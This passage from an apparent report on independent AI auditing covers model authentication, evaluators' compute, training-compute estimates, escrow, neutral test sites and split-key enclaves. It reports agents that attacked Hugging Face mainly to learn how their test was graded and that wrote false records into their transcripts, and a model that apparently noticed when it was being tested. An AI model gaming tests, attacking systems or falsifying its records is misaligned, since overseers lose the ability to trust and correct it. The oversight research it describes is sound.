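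Someone then has to decide which changes require a new test. If the company decides, it can call any change minor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. An auditor could, for example, require a full evaluation for any change to the weights but accept new filters that pass a short standard test.

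Hardware attestation also moves trust from the AI company to the chip maker. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, and a company that runs its own data centres has physical access to the chips and plenty of time to attack them. The chip maker may also not be independent. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon supplied both the protected hardware and the computers it ran on. Google designs many of the chips that run its own models, so in an audit of Google, the attestations would come from the audited party.

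Running the same test on chips from different manufacturers would make the result harder to fake. It would also put the weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any one chip could expose them. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that can rule out serious deception by the company, and they don't consider such audits feasible yet.

Even a perfect chip can authenticate only the answers it signs. A company could attach signed reports to everything it sells and run a different model in-house without them. The unreleased research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside customers, so nobody would have noticed that its reports were missing. The Banbury centre could similarly compare binaries only for products it knew about.

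### When the same system behaves differently under test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. The software used clues such as the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running to detect laboratory tests, and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Comparing software fingerprints would not have exposed the fraud, because the tested cars ran the same software as those sold to customers.

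An AI model can also behave differently when tested, without anyone having programmed it to. Test questions are often tidier or more dramatic than real requests, and a model may notice this, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to in Apollo Research's tests in 2026. A model that notices a test may still behave as it normally would, so signs of awareness don't show how often Astra changed its behaviour. But beliefs about testing can affect what models do, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find out how their test was graded.

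Investigators could look in Volkswagen's software for the code that detected emissions tests, but nobody has a reliable way to find similar test detection in a model's billions of weights. An evaluator with white-box access can try to suppress the internal activity that seems to go with recognising a test, then see whether the model behaves worse. She can also make her tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real requests with the personal details removed.

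Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, which didn't require the company's permission. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to study what it does for real users, and most of the evidence of this is in the company's logs.

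## Compute: the auditor's own supply and the record of its use

An auditor can spend a few cents to check which model a service is running, but finding out what the model can do costs far more. Every token a model reads or writes takes computing power, and an agent can use millions of tokens on one long task. Evaluators often get this compute free from the company whose model they are testing. For example, OpenAI is covering the compute for Transluce's assessment, although Transluce can also run some of its own software and tests on the models.

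A theft from METR gives an idea of the amounts involved. In March 2026 someone stole a key to the account METR uses for publicly available models, and over three weeks used up credits worth about $600,000. METR (2026) explained that it was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so many tokens, and because error messages about usage limits were already common. A developer had given METR the credits, so METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

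A company can stop giving an evaluator credits. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, therefore treat credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, but treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor can't withdraw it at will. In the 12 African projects they studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for compute, data or access to models were never more than partly independent. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to repeat a test. In three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, they found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for one exercise, but the published record doesn't show it running any model.

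### How a supplier can limit a test

A rate limit caps how much a customer can use a model in a given time. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic sets separate limits for each organisation on requests per minute, tokens read and tokens written. OpenAI has six kinds of limit for each model, and a customer who reaches any of them gets an error message.

Evaluators of unreleased models may have less capacity than ordinary customers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers, so they quickly hit its limit. Suppose four evaluators equally share a connection that handles a million tokens a minute for five days. Each can use 1.8 billion tokens, enough for 360 attempts at long tasks if each attempt takes 5 million tokens. Terminal-Bench, a public test for agents described in *Efficient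 Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, so a test of that size would need 445 attempts, more than any of them could make.

Fewer attempts also make rare behaviour easier to miss. If the model does something dangerous once in every 200 attempts, the auditor has a 16% chance of never seeing it in 360 attempts. If she had the connection to herself, she could make 1,440 attempts, and the chance would fall below 0.1%.

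A cap on the compute for each attempt can hide an ability altogether. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that gave models $300 of compute for each of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two. In further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up, it solved three more, at costs of $363 to $1,384, all above the original cap. A cap could hide a model's hacking ability in the same way.

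The supplier can also learn what the auditor is planning. Usage records show when she is busy and which models she is concentrating on. If the company keeps her requests, it can read her questions too. METR uses some public models with zero data retention, a setting under which the provider doesn't store requests and answers, but the provider can still see how much METR uses them. If the auditor works on the company's own computers, the company may also be able to see her notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control by the developer over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine her independence. Companies have a good reason to watch for unusual use, as the theft from METR showed, but they could do that by monitoring totals without reading the questions.

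### What a serious evaluation costs

Running one agent through a set of public tests is fairly cheap, but costs rise quickly with longer tasks, more models and repeated attempts. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, a comparison of nine models on nine tests cost about $40,000. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because agents are unreliable. On one customer-service test, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed eight times.

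| Work | Compute cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight public tests | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt at each of 68 mathematical problems | About $20,000 | Epoch AI |
| Nine models on nine tests, 21,730 attempts in all | About $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| All of GPT-6 Astra's attempts at the 68 problems | Over $220,000 | Epoch AI |
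| Analysis of the Hugging Face attack | About $400,000 | METR |

These figures leave out staff costs. The compute alone for METR's investigation was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire limited audit. Materials can be expensive too. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a realistic hacking test might require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

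Researchers can cut the compute for simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in almost the same order. For tests of agents, the best reduction is a factor of two to 3.5. A safety evaluator would probably save less, because she needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. A shorter test that ranks models correctly may leave out the one task that would have revealed this.

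### Other sources of compute

An evaluator with enough money can pay for its own compute. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which would cover many evaluations even after paying staff. Few other evaluators have nearly that much money. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. A pooled fund could help smaller groups, and some of METR's donations already come from such funds, but there doesn't seem to be a large one dedicated to evaluators' compute.

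Money doesn't help much if only one company can run the model. An evaluator who pays for every token of an unreleased model still has to connect through the developer and accept its rate limit.

Public computers are independent of the developer but don't have its weights. Britain's Isambard-AI, for example, has about 5,400 AI chips, enough to run many copies of a published model, though researchers in many fields share them. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST (2026) introduced a programme that tests models on its own infrastructure with questions it keeps secret. The programme is voluntary and in its initial phase, so it is too early to know how many of the largest models it could handle.

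A neutral cloud account can hide an evaluator's identity and spending from the developer. Several developers sell their models through large cloud providers as well as directly, so the evaluator can buy access from a provider like any other customer. This works only for released models with their usual filters. Some of these providers have also invested in the developers.

For unreleased models, the most practical improvement may be a better contract. The company could still pay for the compute, but it would promise a fixed number of tokens at a minimum speed, agree not to read the auditor's requests, and give up the right to cancel. The AEF-1 standard already calls for enough compute for exploratory testing. Someone would have to work out how much is enough for each kind of audit, which can't be determined from the small probes Goyal and colleagues used.

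### Estimating how much compute a developer used

Outsiders also want to know how much compute the developer itself used, both to find undeclared training runs and because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount. The developer or its cloud supplier holds the records.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the standard estimate:

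Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Suppose a developer says it trained a model for 90 days on 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just below a legal threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer left out another 5,000 chips that ran for the same time at the same utilisation, they would add about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, bringing the true total to about 1.09 × 10²⁶, above the threshold.

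The developer could also cross the threshold without extra chips if utilisation were 43% or training lasted 97 days. An estimate with a 10% margin of error therefore couldn't show whether the law applies.

Peak speed depends on how the chip stores numbers. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many with 8-bit ones. Developers' counts can also differ because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, and a developer may or may not count these repeats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reports 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, including repeats. If the 9.3 × 10²⁵ in the example above left out repeats in the same proportion, the chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁶. Two honest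 people could therefore put the same training run on different sides of the threshold unless the rule says what to count.

### Counting chips and measuring power

An auditor can check a declared total against all the computation the developer's chips could have performed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of compute accounting, in which the declared uses should ideally add up to 100% of the compute used. Suppose the developer has 50,000 chips and says 30,000 trained the new model while 15,000 served customers. The other 5,000 need an explanation, because they could have supplied the missing 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The auditor must also check that the 15,000 were serving customers.

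This calculation depends on knowing how many chips there are. Sales records come from the chip maker, so the developer can't simply rewrite them. But they show what a company bought, not what it still has or has rented elsewhere, and chips often pass through distributors and small resellers. American export rules don't require most buyers to keep inventory logs. The central register that Avellar and Grunewald propose would make chips easier to count.

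Inspectors can count the chips on site. If sales records list 35,000 chips at a data centre but 5,000 are somewhere else, an inspector who asks to see a random 20 has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. She must also check that the chips she is shown are real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works.

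A chip can also help prove where it is by replying to a server at a known location. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Cheating is possible, for example by using unusually fast cables to make a chip seem closer than it is. The method can't show what the chip is calculating, and a chip in storage can't reply.

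Power use is harder to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 30,000 chips use 42 megawatts and another 5,000 would add 7 megawatts. The electricity company's meter would show the increase if all the chips were in one building, but the developer could say that it used the extra power to serve customers.

Baker and colleagues suggest looking at patterns over time as well as totals. Sensors outside the chips could record power use and data traffic, and the auditor could check whether the readings fit each declared job. Training might show a regular rhythm as thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results, while customer traffic would rise and fall with demand. A developer might be able to imitate the expected pattern, however, and nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated these checks in a large commercial data centre.

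None of these measurements helps with a data centre the auditor doesn't know about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on individual facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s.

### Re-running part of the training

Saved checkpoints offer a more direct check on what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a way to use them in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It works roughly like this:

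1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, in memory that the developer can't alter.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including the data, settings and checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their fingerprints and asks for the part of a transcript that matches each one. A fingerprint that matches nothing may come from an undeclared run.
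4. She repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares her result with the one the developer saved.

The transcript has to go back to the random numbers that training started from. Otherwise the developer could begin it at a half-trained model and leave out the earlier compute. Even a complete transcript would not account for chips that no inspector sampled or compute spent on a different model that generated some of the training data.

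The same year, Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud used small language models to test ways of verifying training transcripts. A model remembers recent training data unusually well, and one method uses this to let the auditor check whether a checkpoint came from the data listed just before it. The proposal as a whole remains untested on a leading company's model. Chips would need new software or hardware for the first step, and an honest repeat of the training may not match exactly because of small rounding differences. The inspector would also need a secure place to work with the weights.

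The inspector would also need a lot of compute of her own. The 90-day run in the earlier example took 64.8 million chip-hours. At the $2.50 per hour that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* assumes for an H100, repeating just 1% of it would cost about $1.6 million. More frequent checkpoints would make this cheaper. If the developer saved enough checkpoints to split the run into 10,000 short segments and faked 10% of them, repeating a random 30 would catch at least one fake about 96% of the time and cost around $490,000. But if the inspector had to use the developer's chips and software, the developer might be able to influence the result.

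*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes that protected processors attach to their results a receipt of how much computing went into them. An auditor could then add up the receipts behind a finished model. This would avoid most of the repeated work, but developers would first have to install the new hardware.

### Cloud providers as record-keepers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud providers keep records of large AI customers' computing and help verify them. The idea is reasonable because providers already measure chip use to bill for it. The auditor would get the figure from the provider instead of the developer, much as a financial auditor confirms a company's balance directly with its bank.

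Avellar and Grunewald describe a method in which the provider would compile its allocation logs, bills and any measurements of utilisation or power, calculate each customer's total, and check it against the hours billed. The provider would report to the regulator or an approved auditor twice a year. They consider the method new and rate its effectiveness as medium, based on their own judgement rather than a test. They suggest applying it only to large customers, because the records are commercially sensitive.

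A bill is good evidence that a customer rented certain chips for a certain time, but it doesn't show how much of the chips' capacity the customer used. If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a standard figure. For 64.8 million chip-hours, assuming 30% utilisation gives 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations and assuming 50% gives 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the choice of assumption would decide whether the developer was over the threshold.

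A developer can also divide its work between providers. If it rents 17,500 chips from each of two companies for 90 days, each provider sees only 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, though the total exceeds 10²⁶. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, much as banks do to detect fraud. The providers would still need to recognise customers that rent through different subsidiaries.

The comparison with a bank works best when the provider has no stake in the developer. Even then, the provider may hesitate to embarrass a valuable customer, as U.S. Bank's staff allegedly did with Peregrine's owner. The provider should therefore have a duty to send the raw logs directly to the auditor, and the developer should not be able to waive that duty by contract.

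Many providers have a financial stake in the developers they supply. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, and all three sell computing power to the developer they funded. An investor may lose money if a report brings new legal duties or delays a model. Its records are still useful, because falsifying a bill would also falsify its own accounts, which a financial auditor checks. But an outside auditor, rather than the investor, should choose the utilisation figure and decide which computing counts as training, with access to the measurements behind the bills.

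When the compute provider is also the developer, no independent party keeps the records. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, largely on its own chips, and Meta also runs large data centres. Internal records may be accurate, but the company's cloud division can't independently confirm them because it is part of the audited party. The SEC's custody rule offers a precedent by requiring extra outside checks on advisers that hold their clients' assets themselves. An auditor could inspect Google's logs without warning and compare them with records from its chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers. Those outside records might reveal 5,000 chips missing from the logs, but the auditor would still need Google's logs and checkpoints to find out what the chips were used for.

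## Custody, escrow and neutral test sites for AI models and records

AI developers keep their own logs and checkpoints, so an auditor who needs them has to ask the company she is auditing. If an outside custodian held copies, she could ask the custodian instead, much as a financial auditor writes to a client's bank. Businesses that depend on other companies' software have used a similar arrangement, called escrow, for decades.

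### How software escrow works

Suppose a hospital runs its pharmacy on a program from a small software company. The hospital has the finished program but not the source code, so if the company closes, nobody can repair it. To reassure the hospital, the company gives a copy of the code to an escrow agent. All three sign a contract that names the company as depositor and the hospital as beneficiary. The contract lists the release conditions, which typically include the company's bankruptcy and its failure to maintain the program.

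If the hospital claims that one of these things has happened, the agent tells the company, which usually has a week or two to object. If the company objects, the agent normally keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides.

A deposit is useless if it lacks a vital file or password, or if the company hasn't updated it for three years. Escrow agents therefore sell several levels of checks. The cheapest confirms only that the files open and match a list. In a fuller check, engineers build the program from the deposited code on a clean computer and compare it with the copy the hospital uses.

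Some escrow agents now accept AI systems. According to *What is AI escrow?* by Codekeeper, which sells the service, a deposit can include weights, training data, prompts and settings. The agent releases the deposit if the vendor fails, stops supporting the system or changes its terms in a way that breaks the customer's operations. These conditions suit a customer who wants to keep using a product, but an auditor would need different ones, such as a serious incident or the company's refusal to provide promised access.

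### What changes for an AI model

Storing a model costs much less than running it. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that keeping a file of several terabytes for 30 years, with backups, would cost about $10,000. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a custodian would need 25 of them just to hold the weights, or 32 if they come in servers of eight. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, 32 chips would cost about $700,000 for a full year, or about $27,000 for a two-week investigation. A custodian would probably store most models and rent chips only when an auditor needed to run one.

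A custodian who holds the weights also needs the code that runs them, along with the hidden instructions, filters and tools the company uses. Some of that code may work only on particular chips. A custodian of Google's models might have to rent chips from Google, which would give Google another chance to refuse access.

Theft would be more serious for a model than for most software, because someone who steals the weights and the code to run them can use the model the same day. A thief who took the pharmacy program would still have to find customers and maintain it.

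Developers also update their models frequently. State of AI's *AI Exit Clauses and Model-Weight Escrow*, an unsigned guide for business customers, recommends quarterly deposits of models that a vendor has fine-tuned for a customer. If a developer changes its model every two weeks, a quarterly deposit will capture about one version in six. Requiring a deposit whenever the developer starts using a new version, whether for customers or only for its own staff, would be safer.

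The custodian has to run each deposit at least once to check it. A fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since the company deposited it, but *Proof of retention* points out that a company could register a file full of zeros and keep that. The custodian could put a few hundred fixed questions to both the deposited model and the live service, and compare the answers. If the company runs the model only in-house, the custodian can't make this comparison unless it can send questions there too.

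### Depositing a checkpoint

In the arrangement closest to software escrow, a company encrypts a model checkpoint, along with the code and settings needed to run it, and sends it to a custodian. Someone else keeps the key, so a thief would have to steal from both. The custodian and the keyholder open the deposit once to check that it works, record its fingerprint and lock it again. They reopen it only if a release condition occurs, and the auditor then examines it on the custodian's premises.

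The company can refuse to deposit the model or dispute its release to the auditor. But once an arbitrator has ruled against it, the company can no longer withhold the model, substitute another or decide how many days the auditor gets. It still has a good deal of control over what the auditor examines, because only the versions it deposited are available.

### Running the model at a neutral site

A deposited checkpoint might sit unused for years, but at a neutral test site, an operator such as a university or a government laboratory would run models routinely. The company would install each new version on the site's computers before launch. Evaluators would send their tests to the operator, which would run them and return the results.

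A company could refuse to install a version, but once it had installed one, it couldn't cut the evaluators' time, slow down their connection or read their questions. Control over access would pass to the operator, who could do all of these things. Authenticity would also improve, but someone would still have to check that customers were getting the same version.

The nearest precedent is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, which had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, the machine is shared with researchers at two other national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The researchers use the model for their own work, not to audit OpenAI. Still, the arrangement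 is good evidence that a leading company will put a closed model on a government computer when it trusts the security and wants the government as a customer. The US standards agency's voluntary programme, which tests models on its own computers, is closer in purpose but has only just begun.

### Copying logs as the company writes them

A company can delete or edit a log after an incident, or hand over only part of it. To prevent this, its systems could send a copy of every entry to an outside custodian within seconds. Each entry would carry a number and the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later removed entry 5,012, the numbers would skip, and entry 5,013 would still contain the missing entry's fingerprint.

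The custodian would keep the entries encrypted, since many would contain users' conversations, and open only those an auditor needed. Leaving the entries with the company and sending out only the fingerprints would be cheaper and more private. An auditor could then detect any later change, but the company could still refuse to show her the entries.

With full copies, the company no longer controls which records are selected or whether they are authentic for any machine it has connected. It can still leave a machine unconnected, but the auditor might notice this by comparing the logs with the compute records, which would show chips in use that had produced no logs.

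In the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a custodian's copy of each message, made as it appeared, would have settled whether OpenAI's agents had edited their message board. But custody would not have corrected the false records that some agents wrote into their own transcripts, because the custodian would have stored them as written.

### Splitting control between the two sides

A company and an auditor can also arrange matters so that neither can use the model alone. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report a trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models. It used a protected machine, or enclave, of the kind that can prove which program it is running. One evaluation went roughly like this:

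1. One side rents the machine, in this case from Google's own cloud business.
2. Both sides check the machine's signed statement of its software.
3. Google DeepMind sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
4. The machine runs the test only after both sides have approved the code. Either can black out parts of its code, and the machine limits those parts to a list of operations that can't send data out.
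5. The evaluator receives overall scores, and the machine shuts down.

Two evaluators used the system, which runs on software written by the non-profit OpenMined. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, brought unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute brought its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean setting. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers. Half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google and the rest for organisations that built the system, supplied questions or ran the tests, so it would be useful for outsiders to try to break the system.

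Trask and colleagues say that the guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. When the cloud provider is also the audited party, the guarantee depends only on the chip maker's honesty, so an auditor of Google would be better off using another company's cloud.

An earlier trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic and what was then Britain's AI Safety Institute. To avoid risking real secrets, they used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five public biology questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the trial took 28 minutes, of which moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds. The two organisations spent the rest writing and approving the test, even with everyone on the same call. The paper also warns that on a large group of chips, the timing of messages between chips might leak details of the model. The Gemini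 trial used only one H100, so this remains untested.

Split control protects both sides' secrets, and it lets the auditor verify what ran. It does nothing about refusal, because either side can withhold approval and whoever rents the machine can switch it off. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that in every use of OpenMined's system up to then, the company could reject any question. In one, the French video site Dailymotion let researchers run code on its private data to find out whether it promoted sexually suggestive videos. They found that it didn't do so disproportionately. Dailymotion had reviewed the question and the code beforehand, and a company that expected a worse answer might have said no. Beers and Toner suggest a law that would make companies comply with important research anyway. (OpenMined lists their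 employer, a research centre at Georgetown University, among its early supporters.)

A third keyholder could also break a deadlock. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 for splitting a key so that any two of three people can rebuild it. Suppose the key is the number 7. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7. Give the company the point (1, 10), the auditor (2, 13) and a trustee (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7, but one point alone fits lines that cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use huge numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point gives nothing away.)

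With the key divided like this, the company can't block a test that the trustee supports, and the auditor can't unlock the model alone. The holders should send their shares of the key only to an enclave running the agreed test. Otherwise, the auditor and the trustee could together unlock the weights and copy them.

| Arrangement | Who holds what | Who can refuse | What the company no longer controls |
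|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited checkpoint | Custodian has an encrypted copy; someone else has the key | Company, before depositing; custodian or arbitrator, afterwards | Authenticity, and entry after a release |
| Neutral test site | Operator has a running copy | Company, before installing; operator, afterwards | Entry and most of authenticity |
| Logs copied outside | Company and custodian both have the records | Company, by not connecting a system; custodian, afterwards | Selection and authenticity of connected records |
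| Split control | Each side keeps its own secrets; an enclave holds both during the test | Either side, unless a third keyholder can overrule it | Authenticity, and entry if there is a third keyholder |

None of these arrangements settles who chooses and pays the auditor or what she may publish. The contract has to cover those separately.

### A refusal after an incident

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI locked the model away for safety. A company whose agents broke into a hospital's computers could do the same and, for that reason, decline to let investigators question the model.

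Suppose the company had agreed a year earlier to deposit every version it used, including internal ones, with a custodian, and to copy its logs there too. The investigators ask for a release on 1 April. The company objects within the ten days the contract allows, arguing that the model is dangerous. The arbitrator agrees, and orders the custodian to run the model in a sealed room with no internet connection, so the safety concern changes where the test happens but doesn't prevent it.

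The investigators would first check that they had the right model. They could feed it the agents' transcripts from the logs and measure the probability it assigned to each word the agents wrote. A different model would usually assign those words lower probabilities. Then they could rerun the events and change one thing at a time. If the agents attacked in 20 of 50 runs under the original instructions and in 2 of 50 after the investigators removed one sentence, that sentence almost certainly contributed to the attacks.

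The investigators would still lack the setting the agents had worked in, including their tools and their connection to a real hospital network. They would have to build an imitation of the network, and the agents might behave differently if they noticed. A full rerun would also be expensive if the incident involved as many agents as the one at OpenAI. If 1,200 agents each used 5 million tokens, a single run would use 6 billion tokens and take 100 hours at a site that handles a million tokens a minute.

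The investigators also couldn't tell from one checkpoint where the behaviour came from. They would need earlier checkpoints and the training data, which the contract might not cover, and they would need to interview staff. If the agents ran on a version the company had never deposited, the investigators might have only the most similar version that it had deposited.

There is no public record of a frontier model being held in escrow for auditors. Trask and colleagues say they know of no outside evaluator who has received unprotected frontier weights so that a test could stay secret. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping that promise would prevent the loss of evidence, but the promise doesn't cover unreleased models or give anyone outside the company a right to use the preserved weights.

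### TikTok and Oracle

One ambitious attempt to place a technology company's systems in outside custody involved TikTok, the video app then wholly controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance. American officials feared that China's government could obtain users' data or influence what they watched. In June 2022 TikTok said it was sending all its American traffic to servers run by Oracle, an American software company. Under a plan known as Project Texas, a separate American subsidiary would control access to the data, and Oracle would inspect the source code, build the app from it and deliver the result to the app stores.

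Oracle would build the public version of the app itself from the code it had inspected, so it wouldn't have to prove that the two matched. This was a clever answer to a problem that Huawei's evaluation centre had faced for years.

In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that TikTok managers had sometimes told staff to share American users' data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels. Oracle could guard the servers that held the data, but it couldn't easily stop an employee with legitimate access from passing it on.

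By then the US government had stopped negotiating over the plan. It told a court in 2024 that it lacked the resources to monitor compliance, and that Oracle would need about three years to review roughly 2 billion lines of code. TikTok, which said it had spent more than $2 billion on the project, argued that the government had abandoned a workable agreement. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

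A joint venture took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Oracle continued to host the data and became responsible for auditing compliance with the security terms. Oracle would fail most tests of an independent custodian because it audits a business whose data it hosts and which it partly owns, and a damning audit would reduce the value of its own shares.

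### The security case against more copies

Every copy of a model is another chance for someone to steal it. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of having its model's weights stolen in a given year, and a less experienced custodian holding a copy has a 3% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one of them is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%, roughly four times the risk without the custodian. If the custodian were as careful as the company, the risk would only about double.

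Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They rated each kind of access for risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks, drawing on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. In their matrix, reading a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Access to the machines that run the model carries a high risk of stolen passwords and of access that outlasts the job. A custodian that stored and ran models would have both kinds of access. Even access limited to asking the model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because an evaluator could train a copy on the answers.

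A "high" rating means only that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. It gives little indication of how often evaluators or custodians lose anything. Hurel and colleagues say the ratings are indicative and some of the threats are hypothetical. They also leave out access by regulators, so the matrix doesn't directly cover a government test site. Google paid for the project, which is a reason to read it carefully, although its conclusion is that companies should make access safer, not refuse it.

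The best example of a leak through outside access is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had distributed the model with few technical restrictions, so a single locked deposit would probably be less risky. The theft of METR's account key in 2026 is also a warning, since the thief went unnoticed for three weeks.

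Hurel and colleagues propose many safeguards. Weights would stay inside enclaves that block any export, logins would expire automatically, staff would pass security screening, and each evaluator would have its security assessed before it got access. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says it is unclear how well audits that rely on verified computing would withstand an auditor who tried to extract the weights.

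*Proof of retention* proposes that companies avoid the extra copy by regularly publishing a short mathematical proof that they still have a file with a registered fingerprint. It calls this strictly safer than escrow. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extensive system, in which the company publishes fingerprints of its model and training data, with a proof that the model was trained on that data. The company can then answer an auditor's question by doing the calculation privately and proving that it did so correctly. The paper proposes this partly because a third party acceptable to both sides is hard to find and often too expensive.

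Both methods protect the weights well and would make it difficult to swap a model or quietly delete it. But the company still has the only copy. If the company declines to do the calculation, the investigators in the hospital case would know that the model existed but still be unable to test it. So escrow seems most justified for models whose misbehaviour could do serious harm, while a proof of retention may be enough for the rest.

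### Tests that also need secrecy

Evaluators, like companies, have secrets to protect. Their questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, because the model may have memorized the answers. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models studied. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may also contain dangerous information.

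Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. *P*<sub>M</sub> is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>M</sub> is the information the owner requires. *P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> are the same sets for the evaluator. The problem is mutual when *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, so that each side needs information the other wants to hide. For instance, the evaluator may need the weights, while the owner may need to see what the evaluator is doing with them.

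At present, the evaluator usually has to expose its questions to the company, because the test runs on the company's computers. The company can promise not to keep the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private questions.

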